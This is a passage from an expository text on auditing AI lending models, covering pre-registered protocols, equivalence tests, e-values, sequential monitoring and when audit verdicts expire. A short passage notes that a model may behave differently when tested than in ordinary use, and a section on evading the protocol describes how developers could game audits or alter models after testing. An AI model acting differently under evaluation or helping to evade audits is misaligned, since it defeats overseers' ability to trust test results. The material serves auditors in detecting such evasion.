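Auditors who choose the margin, the perturbation or the error rates after seeing the data can influence the result, even unintentionally. They should therefore record these choices before testing, along with what will follow from each possible verdict. Huang and Hooker ask for the same practice in their audits of insurers.

### The written protocol

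A protocol for the lender's postcode claim could look like this. Effects are in points, where 1 point is 0.01 on the refusal score.

| Decision | Entry for the postcode claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | Among refused applicants, including those with low debt ratios, postcode moves the average score by less than 3 points in either direction |
| Model | The version in use, identified by a digital fingerprint |
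| Null hypothesis | Postcode moves the average score by 3 points or more, so the lender has to show otherwise |
| Perturbation | Swap in the postcode of a refused applicant with a similar rent and property value |
| Margin | 3 points |
| Artifact bound | 1 point, from reference models that the auditor trained |
| Controls | 40 models with a planted penalty of 5 points; if any of them passes, the auditor gives no verdict |
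| Error rates | 5% false clearance; about 80% power if postcode has no effect |
| Sample | 900 refused applicants, analysed once |
| If the claim passes | The lender may tell applicants that postcode had a negligible effect on average |
| If the claim is false | The lender withdraws the statement and corrects past notices |
| If the result is unresolved | The lender stops making the statement until it passes a new test |
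| Expiry | After a year, a model update or a stated change in the mix of applicants |

The auditor has to settle the artifact bound before choosing the sample size. With a bound of 2 points, no result from 900 applicants could pass, because the 90 per cent interval would be wider than the range it must fit within. He would need about 3,400 applicants, as calculated earlier.

Huang and Hooker also recommend sending all the queries within a short period, in case the developer updates the model partway through. They record the model version beside every result and store the data with a fingerprint that would reveal later changes.

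Even a well-planned audit can fail because of faulty software. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe faults in their own perturbation tests of AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On two benchmarks, one kind of formatting change never reached the model because the scoring program rebuilt every question without it. An earlier check had missed this because it examined a different program. While repairing the tests, they introduced another fault that made some measured changes exactly zero. Neither fault would have been visible in the published numbers, and either would help a lender that wanted to show no effect. The auditor should therefore keep a log of the exact applications that the model scored.

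### Three results for the same claim

Suppose the auditor tests 900 applicants and measures an average effect of 0.8 points. The standard error is 20 / √900, or 0.67, so the 90 per cent interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.9. He then widens it by the artifact bound, as the equivalence test requires.

| Measured effect | 90% interval | Artifact bound | Possible reliance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
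| 0.8 | −0.3 to 1.9 | 1 | −1.3 to 2.9 | The claim passes |
| 0.8 | −0.3 to 1.9 | 2 | −2.3 to 3.9 | Unresolved |
| 6 | 4.9 to 7.1 | 1 | 3.9 to 8.1 | The claim is false |

The first two rows have identical test results and differ only in the auditor's belief about the artifact, so the auditor should report the bound at which the verdict would change. The claim in the first row passes with any bound up to 1.1 points, and the claim in the last row is judged false with any bound up to 1.9. A reader who thinks the artifact could be 1.5 points will accept the last verdict and reject the first.

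An unresolved result doesn't mean that the claim is probably false. *REACT to NHST* (2023), which calls this verdict "agnostic", points out that an ordinary equivalence test doesn't distinguish it from a finding that the effect is too large. Treating the two alike can be unfair to a lender. If postcode really moved the average score by 2 points and there was no artifact, the claim would be true, but the test in the protocol would leave it unresolved about 95 per cent of the time.

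Keeping the verdicts separate also lets the burden of proof depend on the consequence. The lender has to show that reliance is below 3 points before it may reassure applicants. A regulator that wants to fine the lender for a false statement has to show that reliance is above 3 points. When the result is unresolved, neither has met its burden, so the lender can't make the statement and the regulator can't impose the fine.

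### What to do when the result is unresolved

The auditor should first find out where the doubt comes from. In the second row of the table, the range of possible reliance is about 6.2 points wide, with 4 points due to the artifact bound and 2.2 to sampling error. If the measured effect stayed at 0.8, the lender would need about 27,000 applicants to pass with an artifact bound of 2. It could pass with the existing 900 if better controls justified lowering that bound to 1.1.

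Greater access to the model helps only in some audits. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, simulated audits of models that predict people's incomes. The auditor queried one person at a time, allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points between men and women, and stopped when the evidence was strong enough. On one dataset, comparing how often the models predicted a high income for each sex took about 2,350 queries on average when the auditor saw only the decisions, and about 710 when the auditor saw the raw numbers behind them. When the comparison covered only people who really had high incomes, the raw numbers gave no consistent advantage. On a second dataset, two models exceeded the limit on this measure, with gaps of about 8 points, yet 70 to 80 per cent of their decision-only audits ended without a verdict.

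Once the auditor knows the source of the doubt, he can choose among several responses:

| Response | Where it fits best | Who bears the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to clear the explanation | A false explanation would do serious or irreversible harm | The developer, and people who would have received a true explanation |
| Clear it provisionally, with a deadline | Harm is low and reversible, and a better test is feasible | People who receive a false explanation in the meantime |
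| Narrow the claim | The data support a weaker statement that is still useful | People who wanted the stronger assurance |
| Restrict the model's use | The decisions themselves could do serious harm | The developer, and people the model would have helped |
| Demand access or retraining | Harm is high and the doubt is about the artifact | The developer pays, and everyone else waits |
| Give the explanation no evidential weight | Other evidence can support the decision | Whoever was relying on the explanation |

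Provisional clearance doesn't postpone the choice, because applicants receive the explanation in the meantime. On the earlier estimates, a false clearance costs applicants $800,000 a year and a false rejection costs them $100,000. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the claim is false, the expected cost over six months is $80,000 for clearing it and $40,000 for refusing. A shorter deadline reduces both figures in proportion, so it limits the loss if the auditor is wrong but can't make clearance the cheaper option. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected costs are $40,000 for clearing and $45,000 for refusing, so provisional clearance is reasonable.

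The clearance should end automatically unless the lender passes a further test. If it continued by default, delay would benefit the lender and harm applicants.

This calculation also assumes that harm builds up steadily and can be repaired. A lender can reconsider a refused applicant, although she may by then have lost the house she wanted to buy, but a surgeon can't undo an operation. If a hospital's software recommends surgery and nobody can tell whether its explanation is faithful, the hospital shouldn't use the explanation to justify operating. It could still use the software to decide which patients a specialist should examine first, provided the specialist also sees the patients the software ranks low.

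The lender might prefer to narrow its claim. If the artifact is no larger than 2 points, the unresolved result supports the claim that postcode moves the average score by less than 4 points. That claim may be too weak to be useful, since an effect of 3.9 points would account for about 520 refusals a year by the earlier calculation. Narrowing the claim to a group of applicants is riskier, because a lender that picks the group after seeing the results is likely to pick one where chance made the effect look small. In that case, it should test the new claim on new applicants.

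It helps to agree on the narrower claim in advance. Li and colleagues had planned for people to check whether their measure tracked what each benchmark was meant to test. When they dropped that check, they followed the fallback in their plan by renaming the measure and withdrawing the claims that depended on the check.

In a dispute over one refusal, a court or regulator can ignore an unresolved explanation and look at the applicant's file. That is fair only if the lender can't cite the explanation as proof that postcode played no part, and the applicant can't cite the failed test as proof that it did.

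Auditors can keep their error rates low by leaving many cases unresolved, as the detector SIFT did when it gave no verdict on about half its cases. They should therefore publish the share of audits they leave unresolved. If that share is high, developers and the public are paying for tests that resolve few cases.

### Signs that someone has evaded the protocol

A lender could try several perturbations and report the one that worked, much as it could report the best of twenty samples. If each of ten independent tries has a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is:

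1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Tests on the same applicants aren't independent, which usually lowers the figure. But the search tends to select perturbations whose artifacts happen to cancel out real reliance, which can raise the figure. The auditor may notice that the reported perturbation isn't in the protocol, or that the query log contains far more altered applications than the reported test needed. If several perturbations seem reasonable, he can name them all beforehand and require the claim to pass with every one.

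The lender could also follow the protocol but keep submitting the same claim until it passes. Cen and Alur note that this problem is worse when nobody knows in advance how many audits there will be. If every audit were entered in a register under the model's fingerprint before testing began, a pass that followed several unresolved audits of the same model would be easy to see.

The auditor should be especially suspicious of an artifact bound supplied by the developer, because the bound decided the verdict in the worked example. One sign of trouble is a bound just small enough for the claim to pass, such as 1.1 points when any bound above 1.103 would make it fail. Another is that the auditor's own reference models produce artifacts larger than the bound. The auditor should train those models, or at least choose the training samples and random seeds, and should set the bound before anyone sees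 the test results.

A model may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use. This can produce a gap between its audit scores and the scores it previously gave similar applicants.

### Looking at the results more than once

Ordinary tests allow only one look at the results, even though auditors often have good reasons to look early or continue testing. If the first 200 applicants show a huge effect, testing 700 more would be wasteful, and if the result after 900 is almost good enough, it seems silly to stop. But if a lender exactly at the margin could stop at any of five equally spaced looks, its chance of a false pass would rise from 5 to about 13 per cent. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking a p-value is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

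E-values, the scores used earlier to limit what a developer could earn, solve this problem. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) explains them as a gamble. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis as each result arrives. The rules ensure that she can't expect to gain if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, her chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. If she reaches $20, the auditor can reject the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level.

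In the lender's audit, the margin is 3 points and the artifact bound is 1, so reliance of 3 points or more implies an average measured effect of at least 2. Let d be the fall in one applicant's score when the auditor swaps her postcode. After each applicant, the sceptic's money is multiplied by:

1 + λ(2 − d)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which she must choose before seeing d. If λ is 0.005, she multiplies her money by 1.01 when an applicant's score doesn't change, and by 0.96 when it falls by 10 points. If d averages 2 or more, the multiplier averages at most 1, so she can't expect to gain.

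A second bet, 1 + λ(2 + d), covers effects in the other direction. The lender passes only if both bets reach $20. To show that the claim is false, the auditor would place two more bets against the assumption that the average measured effect lies within 4 points of zero. Either bet alone could show this, so each must reach $40 to keep the overall error rate at 5 per cent. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops a more general e-value version of the two one-sided tests.

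The auditor can stop for any reason. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) includes stopping on a manager's instructions.

This freedom can require a larger sample. If postcode has no effect and there is no artifact, about half of lenders would pass by the 760th applicant, but it would take about 1,200 applicants for 80 per cent to pass, compared with 857 for a single test. One reason is that the $20 threshold is often stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes a test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent and a true rate of 3.2 per cent. It shows how to lower the threshold when the auditor sets a maximum sample size and can calculate how the score behaves under the null hypothesis.

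E-values are most useful after an unresolved result. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that if someone starts a second study because the first was promising but inconclusive, the two e-values can be multiplied. Suppose both of the lender's bets stand at $6 when the first audit ends. If each grows fourfold in a second audit of new applicants, both reach $24 and the lender passes. But the lender can't leave out a bad first result. If one bet had ended the first audit at $0.30, it would have to grow 67-fold in the second for the lender to pass. The claim, the margin and the model must also stay the same in both audits.

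An auditor who prefers intervals can construct one that remains valid each time the results are checked. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses a pair of bets for each possible value of the effect and keeps the values that neither bet has ruled out. The auditor could then widen the interval by the artifact bound and apply the three verdicts after every batch of applicants.

None of this protects against a search through many perturbations. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), about a similar problem in particle physics, explains that e-values correct for looking repeatedly over time but not for this kind of search. They do make the search easier to correct for, because the average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even if the tests are related. If one of ten perturbations gave an e-value of 100 and the other nine gave 0.5 each, the average would be 10.45,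 which is below the threshold of 20, although the best result alone would clearly pass.

E-values don't protect against artifacts either. If a lender relied on postcode but the swap hid more of that reliance than the bound allows, both bets would keep growing and the lender would eventually pass.

### Searching for a penalised district

With e-values, an auditor can also decide whom to test next as results come in, which would help him find a penalty that affects only one district. Zhou and colleagues studied this kind of search for groups on which an AI system performs badly. They test two opposed null hypotheses at once. The first is that no sizeable group falls below a required standard, and the second is that the auditor's search will find such a group. Rejecting the first shows a fault, rejecting the second means the system has passed, and rejecting neither leaves the audit inconclusive.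 As with the two one-sided tests, they don't need to correct for running both.

The auditor can report a fault as soon as he has enough evidence. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an auditor who already knew where the fault was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases. A pass takes longer, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can certify one better than chance until the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance, because the next case might always lead him to the fault.

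A pass also depends on how well the auditor searched. When Zhou and colleagues used simpler strategies, such as sampling evenly from every known group, faulty systems often passed. They warn that a pass shows only that the system survived that particular search. They also audited software that extracts social information from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall but only 58 per cent in its worst category.

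### When a verdict expires

A verdict applies to one version of a model and one population of applicants. If the lender updates the model, the old verdict still covers people whom the old version refused. It covers new decisions only if the update falls within an agreed change control plan; otherwise, the lender has to prove its claim again.

The verdict can also become wrong if the applicants change but the model doesn't. In the earlier example, a model adds 20 points to the scores of applicants from a single district. If 4 per cent of refused applicants live there, the average effect is 0.8 points, the same as in the worked example. If the lender opens a branch nearby and the share rises to 20 per cent, the average becomes 4 points and the claim is false. The worked example passed with only 0.1 points to spare, so a rise of half a percentage point in that share could have been enough.

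The protocol should therefore name the changes that will end the verdict, such as a shift of more than 1 percentage point in any district's share of refused applicants. The limit should be tighter after a narrow pass. When the mix changes, the auditor can first reweight his old results to match it, much as Chugg and colleagues do with data that don't represent the population. This requires no new tests, but the new estimate would be rough because only about 36 of the 900 applicants would have come from the penalised district. He would also have to check that his artifact bound still holds for the new applicants.

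Legal rules more often tie audits to dates and changes to the system. Besides New York's yearly audits of hiring tools, Cen and Alur list the EU's AI Act, which provides for a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially, and Canada's directive on automated decisions, which combines scheduled reviews with reviews after changes. An annual audit would miss the new branch for up to a year.

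Continuous monitoring could reveal sooner that the postcode effect has moved outside the margin. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes e-values as a way to monitor a model in use while limiting false alarms, no matter when monitoring stops. The lender's auditor could keep swapping postcodes for a sample of new applicants and use e-values to test the presumption that the effect is still within the margin. Chugg and colleagues tried a similar method on census data, replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Their test detected the change and kept false alarms within the intended rate. Repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms.

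A sceptic who has bet against a compliant model for months may have little money left when the model changes, so she could take a long time to reach the threshold. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the initial stake among bets that start at different times. But the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model still complies, just as a non-significant result doesn't prove that an effect is zero. Monitoring can therefore end a clearance early, but the lender needs a new test to extend it.

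A dishonest lender might change its model straight after the audit. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, point out that the new model could still match the audited model on every application the auditor tested. In their example, the auditor queries half the members of one group, and the company then changes its decisions for the other half, which can shift that group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points. They show how to choose queries so that every model consistent with the answers has nearly the same gap in approval rates between groups. This works only if the auditor knows what family of models the company uses, and a large neural network could match 900 answers while treating other applicants very differently. Comparing the fingerprint recorded with each refusal to that of the audited model is simpler, but someone other than the lender must be able to check that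 the recorded fingerprint is genuine.
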